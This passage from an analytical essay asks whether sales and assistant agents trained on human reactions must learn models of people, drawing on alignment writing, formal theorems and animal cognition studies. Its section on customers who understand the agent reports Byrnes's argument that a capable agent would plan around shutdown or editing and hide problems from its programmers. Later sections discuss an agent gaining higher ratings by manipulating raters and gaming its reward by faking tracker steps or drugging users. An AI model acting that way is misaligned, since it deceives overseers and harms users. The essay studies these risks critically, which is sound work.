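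An exchange in the comments under *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, bears on the limits of relearning. Byrnes works on how to make reinforcement learning agents pursue the goals their designers intend. One reader suggested that training might give an agent heuristics, pulls and aversions that it doesn't necessarily understand and that needn't produce coherent behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes answered that he was assuming continual learning, so an unfamiliar situation stops being unfamiliar once the agent has acted in it. He allowed exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids.

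Many actions in selling are irreversible. A customer who sees a false "sold out" label and leaves may never come back, even if the agent treats the next customer better. Losing one customer per surprise matters little when surprises are rare, but relearning also takes time. The three-page test needs about 50,000 visitors, which is roughly two and a half weeks of traffic at a million visitors a year. The shop can keep up if tastes shift every few months, but not if they shift every week, because the test would be out of date before it ended. The assistant with ten ingredients and 50 kinds of customer needs 1.68 million visitors, or 20 months of traffic. If a recession changed hundreds of small preferences at once, an agent that only counted sales would be very slow to find out, whereas one that represented customers as short of money could revise many predictions together.

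So novelty favours an agent that knows why people buy, but how much depends on how fast the shop changes and how serious the first mistakes are. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a comparison of human causal thinking with machine learning, gives some support to both sides. It calls model-free reinforcement learning a prime example of adaptive behaviour in a reactive system without any explicit internal model, but says that humans, as generalist problem-solvers, benefit from planning with an approximate internal model of the world. The model-free agent could still have an implicit model, and a benefit to humans doesn't show that a model is necessary, especially for a shop assistant, which is much less general than a human.

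### Customers who remember

Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months, even through steps that bring no immediate benefit or do short-term harm. Over that time, a customer changes, partly because of the agent. She comes to trust its advice, or stops reading it, or regrets the jacket it sold her. Her reaction today then depends on changes that began weeks ago and don't appear on today's screen, so the agent must keep track of them to act well.

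However, the agent need not keep track of anything in the customer's head. Suppose a first reminder about an unfinished purchase sells to 8% of recipients, a second in the same month to 4%, a third to 2% and a fourth to 1%. Each reminder also drives 3% of recipients to unsubscribe, and each person who leaves would later have made half a purchase on average. Each reminder therefore loses 1.5 future sales per 100 recipients, so the third is still worth sending and the fourth is not. The agent only has to count its own reminders to follow the rule "no more than three a month", without representing the habituation and annoyance that a psychologist would describe.

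Counting reminders is not enough when people tire of them at different rates. Suppose two customers have each had three reminders, and one opened every message within the hour while the other deleted them all unread. The agent should probably write again to the first but not the second, so it has to use their reactions as well as its own actions. It can't store a separate rule for every history, because with ten possible actions and two possible reactions per visit, twelve visits allow 20¹², or about four quadrillion, different histories. It has to group histories that call for the same treatment. Its internal state then differs between patient and impatient customers, which makes it a user-type representation (level 2).

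An agent with a single fixed goal may not need to predict what each person will do, because a value function can be enough, as it was with the customer who learned to wait for codes. Delayed consequences slow the learning of that function but don't make it impossible. If regret over a jacket takes eight weeks to show, the agent can learn from each sale only after eight weeks. The case for a predictive response model (level 3) needs the further premise that the agent must serve many different long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove a result of this kind, in which the agent's world model has to become more accurate as the goals get longer.

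### Customers who understand the agent

People also adapt to the agent on purpose. Shoppers may discover that leaving a jacket in the basket brings a discount code by email. Suppose 100 visitors put a jacket in their baskets. Sixty are willing to pay the full price, which earns the shop £40 per jacket. The other 40 hesitate and leave, and a code that costs the shop £15 per sale wins back 20 of them. Without codes, the shop earns 60 × £40 = £2,400. Sending a code to everybody who abandons a basket earns it another 20 × £25 = £500.

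Then the willing buyers learn that pretending to hesitate gets them a code. Each one who pretends costs the shop £15, so the codes lose money once 34 of the 60 are doing it. If all 60 do it, the shop earns only £2,000. An agent rewarded for sales rather than profit would lose no reward. The agent now sees identical abandoned baskets from people with different beliefs about it. Similarly, someone who suspects that the assistant charges eager buyers more will hide her eagerness.

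This argument seems to lead to level 4. If people's reactions depend on what they expect the agent to do, and their expectations depend on how it has treated them, then an agent that represents those expectations can predict how its next change of policy will affect them. But even without representing anyone's beliefs, an agent can compare a month with codes to a month without, as in the batching method of Arora and colleagues, and discover that codes no longer raise its reward. It can also remove the reason to pretend by never sending codes.

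The problem with this reply is that month-long trials allow only twelve a year, whereas the original shop had a million visits to learn from. An agent with thousands of possible policies again has too many to test, and the shortfall is much larger than before. Strategic customers therefore don't make a model of beliefs logically necessary, but they can make learning without one far too slow. Of the four arguments, this one gives the best practical reason to expect something at level 4, at least where customers talk to one another and the shop has many policies to choose from.

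Byrnes extends this reasoning to an agent's programmers. If they might switch the agent off or edit it, he argues, a sufficiently good planner will treat this as another obstacle to plan around, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Its plan might include keeping the programmers from noticing that anything is wrong. Such sustained deception seems to require tracking what someone believes. But Byrnes assumes a very capable planner, and the agents he studies are model-based by design. *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up from June 2025, likewise concerns future systems with a capacity for open-ended autonomous learning that current language models lack. His argument is about what such an agent would do with its understanding of people, and it doesn't establish that a model-free seller of jackets would acquire any.

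### Models that nobody meant to build

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant ask AI safety researchers to put more effort into powerful systems that don't model humans, and explain why this is difficult.

Kumar and Garrabrant define a human model broadly. Their definition covers any model grounded in expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, or in the processes that generate those expressions. It also covers models that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour. Their example is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a predictor might consist entirely of response regularities (level 1). Their claim that human models are hard to avoid is therefore much weaker than the claim that capable systems must represent beliefs and desires.

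They use the phrase "implicit human models" for information about people that enters through the task itself. Someone asking a system to design a city's mass transit can hardly specify the job without modelling its riders. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. By this reasoning, a sales assistant is an extreme case, because every reward it receives is a human reaction. But information about people isn't necessarily a model of them. A puzzle solver might learn that the exit is usually on the left without learning that the puzzles have designers.

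Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that modelling humans could be the best way to do well at some tasks. One reason they give is that developers may want to copy certain human abilities, and those abilities may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. They also think that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, which would mean that the outcome depends heavily on the training material and not on capability alone.

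Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits applies more directly to agents that learn from ratings. A transit plan can win approval because it is good or because it looks good. If the system that produced it has a model of its judges, their approval is weaker evidence that the plan is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material. Byrnes makes a similar distinction in the comments under his post. He thinks a reward button pressed by a human would work for a time if the agent's job is to make money, because the human can check the bank account. He thinks it would not work for AI alignment research, because the agent would come to care about producing output that convinces the human. When looking good is easier than being good, an agent can earn higher ratings by learning about its raters.

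Even so, a system can fool its judges without modelling them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that developers who reject every design that looks flawed, and adjust the system until one passes, are selecting for designs that get past them. This happens whether or not the system contains a human model, though they think the pressure is weaker without one. Natural selection similarly gave the hammer orchid a lure that fools male wasps, though the orchid has no model of them.

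### Understanding people and caring about them

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, an agent that understands people might not care about them. Much of Byrnes's reply is about the difference between recognizing human distress, as Silver and Sutton hope agents will, and wanting to avoid causing it. He imagines an observer who sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue and learns what Ahmed wants and believes, and that people who stand in the queue get ice cream. The observer still won't want to join the queue unless he already likes ice cream. Byrnes notes that hunters and soldiers use their understanding of other minds on the animals and people they are about to kill. Smart sociopaths can pass the Sally-Anne test, which requires predicting that somebody will look for an object where she left it, even though it was moved while she was away.

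Byrnes goes on to predict that agents trained on the rewards Silver and Sutton describe would be callously indifferent to people. That prediction rests on a claim about rewards, not on how well the agents understand people. He thinks that something in the human brain's reward function makes kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves, that nobody yet knows how this works, and that nothing in Silver and Sutton's proposal would reproduce it. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that a good psychological model makes it much easier to manipulate people, because it reveals what mistakes they are likely to make. An agent that has no such model and relies on regularities in how people respond is not necessarily gentler. It will badger a customer if that sells jackets, and leave her alone if complaints reduce its reward.

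The arguments from data, novelty, long horizons and strategic customers all rest on the assumption that the agent can raise its reward only through people's reactions. Some of Byrnes's examples don't fit that assumption. If the reward for improving a user's fitness depends on the steps her wearable tracker registers, he suggests, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on sleep, it could drug her. An agent that can raise its reward in these ways has less reason to model people, although it would still have to get the tracker off the user's wrist to use the paint shaker.

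## What theorems prove about predictive models inside capable agents

The informal arguments suggest only that an agent may learn too slowly if it doesn't model people. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 prove, under stated assumptions, that a successful agent must have learned particular information. The proofs depend on how well the agent performs and not on how engineers trained it, so they also cover model-free agents.

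The good regulator theorem of 1970 is famous for the claim that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. But as Richens and colleagues point out, a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a "model" in the theorem's sense. Their main theorem, Theorem 1, reaches the much stronger conclusion that an agent good enough at enough long goals must have learned the probabilities with which its actions change the world.

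### Goals with many steps

Theorem 1 concerns agents that accept goals as instructions and can act differently for each one. The simplest goal is to reach one of a given set of states now, on the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

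The agent doesn't have to be optimal. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The failure rate is a form of regret, measured in chances of success instead of total reward.

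Any such agent's policy is enough to estimate every transition probability in the environment, with an error that shrinks as n grows. Someone could do this without seeing inside the agent, by giving it goals and noting its first action for each.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose that when the shop's assistant shows reviews to a visitor on a jacket page, there is a 30% chance that the visitor will add the jacket to her basket. To discover this number, the outsider gives the assistant an either-or goal. It must either put up a winter banner and then have the jacket added to a basket *at most* k times in ten tries, or put up a summer banner and then have it added *more than* k times. The assistant has to show the reviews on every try, so it can't influence the count and can only choose the banner.

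With k = 2, the count is at most 2 with probability 38% and more than 2 with probability 62%, so the summer banner is better. With k = 3, the probabilities are 65% and 35%, so the winter banner is better. An optimal agent therefore switches banners at k = 3, which is a rate of 0.3 over ten tries. If the true chance were 60%, the agent would switch at k = 6. In general, it switches at the median of the count, which is within 1 of the average.

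Ten tries give only a rough estimate, because the agent would also switch at k = 3 if the true chance were 35%. More tries make the estimate more precise. Imperfection in the agent makes it less precise, but only when the two alternatives are about equally good. With δ = 0.1, the agent still has to switch at k = 3, because choosing the wrong banner at k = 2 or k = 3 would reduce its chance of success by much more than a tenth. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the outsider would learn only that the chance is roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

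The outsider can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state. The agent doesn't need to carry out the ten tries, because the banner already shows which alternative it chose.

### How accurate the model must be

Each try adds two subgoals (show reviews to a visitor on the page, then get the required outcome) and the banner adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues prove that

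|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the outsider's estimate. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 at n = 11, 0.07 at n = 101 and 0.02 at n = 1,001.

Long goals can make up for low reliability. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the error is at most about 0.21 at n = 101 and 0.06 at n = 1,001. When δ is very small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to δ/√n plus 1/n.

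The bound is less informative for rare events, and most sales are rare. If 3% of visitors buy and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of depth 101 might still be wrong by 2.5 percentage points, which is almost the whole rate. Lowering the bound to a quarter of a point, enough to tell a page that sells to 3.0% of visitors from one that sells to 2.5%, requires a depth of about 10,300. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, may not have to learn some unlikely transitions.

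A test of the method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition that failure be limited for *every* goal. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 4%.

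This result makes the theorem more relevant to real agents, which are bound to fail badly at something. But the environment was tiny and contained no people, and the agents didn't learn by maximizing one reward through their own trial and error.

### From general agents to a sales agent

The assistant in the shop has only one goal, to sell. The outsider can't ask it to choose between "at most three baskets" and "more than three", because its policy doesn't take goals as an input. If it is excellent at selling but useless at everything else, Theorem 1 implies nothing about it. The same paper's result about agents that are optimal one step ahead shows that even competence at many goals is not enough if all the goals end with the next step.

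Some agents that learn from human reactions do have many goals. Silver and Sutton's proposed assistant would help one user get fitter and another learn Spanish, with a different reward for each. But being competent at both isn't the same as being competent at many goals *involving the same transitions*, which the proof uses. A sales assistant would come closer if the shop could tell it to bring a customer back within a week, then to sell her a coat without a discount, then to get her to recommend the shop to a friend. To do all of these well, it would need information about how the same customer reacts to the same messages.

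The theorem also makes assumptions about the environment that are hard to reconcile with human customers. It assumes that the number of states is finite and that the transition probabilities stay fixed. A change in fashion violates the assumption of fixed probabilities, unless the description of the state includes the fashion. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if a customer leaves for good after an insult.

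A customer's memory causes a deeper problem. The outsider estimates how she reacts to a message by giving the agent goals that require sending it many times *in the same state*, but she remembers the message after the first try. If the state includes her memories, it may never recur. If it leaves them out, the probability of her reaction may change between tries. The shop can avoid this by using a new visitor for each try, but then the 30% describes visitors in general, and an accurate model of it contains nothing about any particular person's mind.

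Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent sees the complete state, so if a customer's mood affects her reaction, the agent must be able to see her mood. This assumption removes much of what makes people difficult to model.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem proves only that the policy contains certain information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could, for example, choose banners from a huge table that lists the best one for every possible k. No entry in the table is the number 0.3, but anyone can find 0.3 by looking for where the best banner changes. This agent would satisfy the theorem without ever simulating a customer. Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't establish how an agent uses its model or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

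The table still qualifies as a predictive response model (level 3), because that level requires only information from which later reactions can be predicted. Once the outsider has all the one-step probabilities, he can chain them to predict any number of steps ahead. The theorem therefore supports level 3 for an agent with many long goals in a stable, visible world. Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free path leads to general agents, meaning that such an agent can't avoid learning a model, even if its designers never give it a component for one.

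Training a shop's assistant for long enough won't necessarily give it a model of the shop's customers. If customers are too unpredictable or changeable for any agent to learn their transition probabilities, no agent will be reliably good at long goals that depend on them. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion about open-ended environments in general, where they expect agents will need to keep learning as they work.

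### Agents that toss coins and states that nobody sees

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always takes the same action in the same circumstances. Real agents often randomize, and an agent that does so might perform adequately without learning the probabilities. Cifuentes shows that only rather poor agents can do this. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the banners achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success, whatever the true probability, so the outsider can't infer that probability from its choices. But if δ is below ½, the agent must favour the better banner whenever one is clearly better, and the outsider can find the point where its preference changes.

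Randomness does make the estimate worse. With L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)) and m tries, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 100 tries, the bound is about 0.07, or about 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to master. The banner goal with ten tries covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. For agents that don't randomize, goals with only two sequences are enough. For instance, the agent may have to choose between getting a basket on the next try and getting *no* basket in the next s tries. At P = 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 34%, so an optimal agent bets on the failures. The chance of four is 24%, so it bets on the basket. These two choices alone place P between about 0.276 and 0.318. This weakens the objection that the theorem only covers agents that can do everything,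 although a pure sales agent still faces no such choices.

The extension to hidden states is harder to apply to people, because the agent's goals must still refer to the true states. In the shop, such a goal might be to leave more than k of the next ten customers *truly* satisfied, whatever they say or do. Cifuentes's proof works because an agent with no idea what state it is in can act at random until it happens to meet all the goal's conditions. The agent needs to know only which alternative is more likely, and it may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Acting at random takes a long time, however, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if delays were penalized, as they are for any agent that discounts later rewards.

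A shop can't reward true satisfaction. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent must learn when its goals refer only to what it observes, but such an agent doesn't need to learn hidden facts that never change its observations.

Suppose one customer keeps returning because she trusts the shop and another because she can't be bothered to look elsewhere. If they would react identically to every message, price and mistake, then every policy earns the same from each. So no level of sales could show that the agent can tell trust from inertia.

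Few mental states are this well hidden. If the shop sends both customers a faulty jacket, the trusting one may feel betrayed and leave, while the other stays. An agent that has to deal with faulty jackets can sell more if it learns this difference. But it only has to learn that one customer is likely to leave and the other isn't, which it can store as a prediction about behaviour without representing trust.

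### Two kinds of customer on the same page

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem that applies more directly to the shop. The theorem is about an agent that works in several versions of an environment, called domains, and must learn from experience which one it is in. A customer's type can serve as the domain, because it stays the same during her visits and changes how she reacts.

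In the earlier example, bargain hunters and worriers reveal their type on Monday but open the same jacket page on Thursday. An agent that sends each type the right message on Thursday must therefore remember something that differs between them.

Yamin and colleagues calculate how large the difference must be. Let ρ be the minimum probability that a good policy reaches the shared page, t the number of steps before it gets there, γ the discount factor, g the value gap between a right and a wrong action on that page, and ε the agent's shortfall from the best possible value. For each type, define

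η = ε / (ργᵗg)

The agent's memory then has one probability distribution when the customer is a bargain hunter and another when she is a worrier. These distributions must be at least 1 − η₁ − η₂ apart in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

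Suppose every customer reaches the shared page after five steps, so ρ = 1 and t = 5. Suppose also that γ is 0.99, the right message is worth 0.2 sales more than any other, and the agent falls at most 0.02 sales short of the best possible result for each type. Discounting to the start reduces the message's advantage to 0.99⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 0.19 sales. Each η is then 0.02/0.19 ≈ 0.105, so the memory distributions must be at least 1 − 0.105 − 0.105 ≈ 0.79 apart.

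Each wrong message on the shared page loses at least 0.19 sales, so an agent with a shortfall of 0.02 can send one to at most 10.5% of each type. It therefore shows reviews to at least 89.5% of worriers but to at most 10.5% of bargain hunters. Only a difference in the agent's memory can produce this gap of at least 79 percentage points. If the two types are equally common, an observer who could read and perfectly interpret that memory would guess the customer's type correctly at least 89.5% of the time.

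The theorem is stated for agents that do well at every goal in some family, but the proof uses only one goal for which the two types need different actions, such as selling jackets. So, unlike Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, the result applies to an agent with a single reward, and it firmly supports the claim that the agent represents the user's type (level 2).

Its conditions still exclude many shops. Memory needn't differ if the screen already shows the customer's type, or if one message works well for both types. If the assistant can correct a wrong message a moment later, the value gap may be only 0.03 sales, and a shortfall of 0.02 is then too large for the theorem to prove any difference in memory.

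The limit on the shortfall must also hold for *each* type, whereas training usually maximizes an average over all visitors, so an agent gains least from representing rare types of people. Suppose only 5% of visitors are worriers and the agent treats everybody as a bargain hunter. It loses 0.19 sales on each worrier but less than 0.01 per visitor on average, so it looks nearly optimal even though its memory contains nothing about worriers.

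Finally, the agent must be able to learn the type from its experience before the decision. Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with the best possible policy for the true type, so any sales it loses while learning the type count towards its shortfall. If nothing on Monday distinguishes the types, memory cannot help on Thursday, and no agent can meet the theorem's condition.

An experiment in a small grid world called ForkWorld shows this. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent can discover whether they are swapped only by trying one of them at the fork.

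An agent without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, although picking either arm would have succeeded half the time. It often stayed near the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and a memoryless agent that received the control setting as input always succeeded. Some of the memory agents' failures probably came from training difficulties, because a recurrent network with the same input succeeded only 78% of the time.

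Yamin and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a given property from a network's internal activity. On the agents' first visit to the fork, the probe's predictions about the controls were 48% accurate, about chance. After the agents entered an arm and came back, its accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% for those with memory but stayed at chance, 50%, for the one without. An experiment with agents in the cooking game Overcooked also fits the theorem.

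An agent's memory can differ between worriers and bargain hunters without containing a model of what will happen next. It might hold only a single number that is high for worriers and low for bargain hunters. To get to level 3, Yamin and colleagues add further goals that each test a prediction about the next step. They prove that if the agent's memory is good enough to estimate the values of all these goals, then someone can decode from it how each action would change the current situation. In ForkWorld, a decoder that used a recurrent agent's memory mispredicted 17% of moves from the fork, against 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. A single sales target doesn't provide these extra goals, so the second theorem gives no reason to expect level 3 in the shop.

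### Bets about what people will do

To address the problem of rare customers, we need a theorem about average performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several, called *selection theorems*, which show that an agent that performs well on a set of tasks must make certain internal distinctions. They cover agents that randomize and agents that see only part of the world.

Nayebi turns predictions into bets. A test consists of a planned sequence of actions and an event that may follow, such as "send no codes for three visits, and the customer buys at least once". The agent bets on whether the event will happen and succeeds if it is right. Let m be the distance between the event's true probability and ½, and w the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of success, is then

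w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the customer buys with probability 0.8, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 0.05 on this test can make the wrong bet only about 7% of the time. If the probability is 0.51, almost any betting behaviour has low regret, so we learn very little from the agent's performance.

The theorem about memory follows from this formula. Suppose two customers are looking at the same page, but their histories make one 80% likely to buy and the other 20% likely. If the agent's memory is in the same state for both, it must bet the same way on both, and its regret will average 0.375 whatever odds it uses. An agent with lower regret on such pairs must therefore have a memory that separates them. Nayebi shows that regret rises in proportion to how often the tests include pairs that the memory wrongly merges. If only one test in a hundred involves such a pair, merging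 all of them adds less than 0.004 to the average regret. The theorem therefore makes the point about worriers precise, since good average performance shows only that the agent's memory makes the distinctions that come up often enough and matter enough.

Like the result from Yamin and colleagues, this theorem concerns histories that call for opposite decisions. Nayebi proves that an agent can always make the best bet without knowing the probabilities. Imagine that a new customer is secretly either loyal and will buy on every later visit, or disloyal and will never buy again, whatever the shop does. In one world, 60% of new customers are loyal, and in another, 90% are. In both worlds, the best bet on any event is "yes" if the event includes the case where she always buys, and "no" otherwise. An agent could therefore win as often as possible on every such bet without any information about whether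 the figure is 60% or 90%.

In technical terms, these fair bets don't identify the *predictive state*, which is the full list of probabilities for the events in the tests. An agent's best bets show only which side of ½ each probability is on. To recover the numbers, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance λ of winning. An agent that prefers the event when λ is 0.55 but the ticket when λ is 0.65 reveals a probability of about 0.6. With K evenly spaced values of λ and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

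2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten values, the typical error is at most 0.05 if there is no regret and at most 0.15 if the average regret is 0.01. With only one value, it can be 0.5, which is no better than guessing ½ every time.

A shop's costs can create something like these lotteries. Suppose the assistant can send a customer a free fabric sample, and the shop makes £40, before the cost of the sample, if she then buys. If nobody buys without a sample, one that costs £4 is worth sending when the chance of a sale is above 10%, and one that costs £20 when it is above 50%. An assistant that decides correctly at many different costs must have information about how likely the sale is. If every sample costs £20, it needs to know only whether the chance is above 50%. So a single reward can require fairly detailed predictions if the decisions that serve it vary enough. This is the best case the theorems offer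 for level 3 in an agent that only tries to make money, and it still concerns particular predictions, not a complete model of the customer.

### Why the theorems stop short of mental states

The theorems support level 2 when the best action depends on remembered differences between customers, and level 3 when an agent must do well at many long goals or make many finely graded decisions. None of them establishes a mental-state model (level 4), which must organize information around beliefs, desires or similar states and transfer to new situations.

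The theorems concern only which histories an agent can tell apart and which probabilities someone could recover from it, so they don't constrain how the agent organizes this information. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither makes unnecessary distinctions, their memories must match up to a relabelling of the states. One agent's memory might describe a customer as "wants the jacket but doubts the size", while the other's contains a list of probabilities for what she will click. If both descriptions separate the same customers, success on the tests cannot favour one over the other.

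When conditions change in a way that reverses the best bets, such as at the start of the sales season, a successful agent's memory must keep track of the change. Nayebi likens a lasting internal variable that does this to an emotion because it affects behaviour across many tasks. The comparison is only with the function of emotions in the agent, not with feelings. It doesn't imply that the agent represents its customers' emotions, so it isn't a step towards level 4.

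Theorem 1 covers new goals in the same environment, so it does not address transfer to situations like the false "sold out" label from the earlier example, which changes the environment itself. A 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents that adapt to a large enough range of changes must learn a *causal* model. Comparing the two results, Richens and colleagues note that adapting to changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, if worry and lingering over the size chart always appear together, an agent can predict what comes next without knowing whether the worry causes the lingering or the chart causes the worry. It needs to know this to predict what will happen if the shop removes the chart.

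The 2024 theorem therefore comes closer to level 4, but a causal model is not necessarily a model of minds. Such a model could connect messages, pages and purchases correctly without dividing what happens in between into beliefs and desires. The theorem also applies only to agents that cope with a wide range of changes, and a shop may only ever test its assistant on a few.

Knowing how people react to each action also doesn't determine what a particular person *would have done* under a different one. Suppose half of all customers buy when they receive a code and half buy when they don't. Perhaps half of them buy in either case and the rest never do. Or perhaps half buy only with a code, while the other half find codes off-putting and buy only without one. The sales rates are identical, so even a perfect model of them can't determine whether a customer who bought without a code would also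 have bought with one. Nayebi uses a pair of models with this structure to prove that such counterfactual questions generally can't be answered from the transition probabilities. An agent might be able to answer them with a theory of what the customer wants and dislikes, but it can earn everything the tests reward without one.

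## How to tell a model of minds from a set of learned behaviour rules

The theorems don't show how an agent organizes what it learns about people. Researchers have to test a trained agent to find out whether it has anything like a mental-state model (level 4), because success at its job is poor evidence of one. The horse Clever Hans, for example, appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

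### Clever Hans

In 1904, a Berlin horse called Hans was famous for doing arithmetic, reading words and telling the day of the week. He tapped out most of his answers with a hoof, and the questioner, usually his owner Wilhelm von Osten, rewarded correct ones with bread, carrots or sugar. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, reports the experiments that explained how Hans did it.

Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when they repeated the tests knowing the answers.

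Tests with large blinders showed that Hans was relying on sight. Wearing them, he answered correctly in two of the 35 tests where he certainly couldn't see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 tests where he could.

Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After asking a question, the questioner leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were making these movements, but anyone who learned to make them on purpose could get whatever answer they wanted. In the sample of card tests Pfungst printed, all the wrong answers were too high (14 for 8, 17 for 10), as one would expect if Hans was waiting for a signal that never came.

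So Hans used a couple of response regularities (level 1) to earn nearly all the available reward, which came entirely from people. His taps closely matched the number the questioner had in mind because the questioner's head moved when the count reached it. An observer who saw only the successful performances could easily have concluded that Hans understood numbers, or even that he read minds.

The case also shows how easily a test can give away the answers. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but his keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those dates. Similarly, a shop might hide a customer's past purchases from its assistant but list its jackets in an order that reflects them. Testers can also find what they expect. Von Osten believed that Hans heard him silently thinking the question, and his own tests seemed to confirm it, but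 Pfungst found that Hans answered just as well when nobody thought the question.

Hans was an easy case because he depended on few cues. An agent that has learned thousands of regularities may perform almost as well when a tester removes one of them.

### The behaviour-rule objection

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that researchers could remove cues forever without discovering whether an animal understands minds. They assume chimpanzees are much more sophisticated than Clever Hans. A chimpanzee that has often seen pursed lips and bristling hair forms a general category, "threat display", and expects a charge to follow. Povinelli and Vonk call this *behavioural abstraction* and think it can explain everything that others explain by mind reading.

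They criticize an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food between them. The subordinate was more likely to go for the food if the dominant had not watched. The subordinate could have understood that the dominant didn't know where the food was, or it could have followed the rule "a dominant who was present and facing the food will go after it". When the experimenters let one dominant watch and then replaced him with another, the rule still predicted the subordinate's behaviour, because the replacement had not been present.

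The general argument is that nobody observes minds directly. To infer that the dominant knows where the food is, the subordinate must first recognize that the dominant was facing it. But the subordinate can then predict his behaviour from that alone, without inferring what he knows. Any experiment in which animals would have to infer a mental state from familiar behaviour therefore has a second explanation that leaves out the mental state.

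One reply is that representing mental states reduces the number of links an agent must learn. Suppose ten clues suggest that a customer thinks a jacket has sold out, and this belief affects ten things she might do. Linking every clue directly to every reaction takes 100 links, but linking them all through a single intermediate variable takes only 20. Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees have intermediate variables, but argue that such a variable could represent a category of behaviour or circumstances, such as "has met signs that the jacket is out of stock". This may defend their view of chimpanzees, but accepting such a variable in an AI agent concedes a lot, because the agent could then handle a new pairing of clue and reaction, which it could not do with a list of 100 separate links.

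Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, makes a related criticism of experiments in which young chimpanzees could beg from either of two trainers, only one of whom could see them. For example, one trainer wore a blindfold over the eyes and the other wore one over the mouth. The chimpanzees often showed no preference. Heyes argues that even perfect choices from the first trial would have shown only which cues the chimpanzees used, not why, because a preference for those cues, learned or innate, could exist without any concept of seeing. She adds that the failures prove little too, because an animal that understands seeing may still need time to discover that seeing is what matters in this task. Similarly, an AI agent's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a model of minds.

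Heyes also rejects the argument that we should prefer mental explanations because they are simpler. Saying that the shop's assistant "thinks she's worried" is easier than describing the network's calculations, but that reflects how people talk and isn't evidence of how the assistant works.

### The goggles test

*The goggles experiment* (Karg and colleagues, 2015) describes a test that Heyes proposed for telling a model of minds from learned behaviour rules. An animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims, and discovers that it can see through only one pair. It then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and the experimenter checks whether it treats them differently. Povinelli and Vonk support a version with a red and a blue bucket, provided that the colours are arbitrary and the animal has never seen anybody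 else act with such a bucket on their head, so that it has no past behaviour to form a rule from. If the animal begged from the person in the see-through bucket, it would apparently be using its own experience to work out what somebody else could see.

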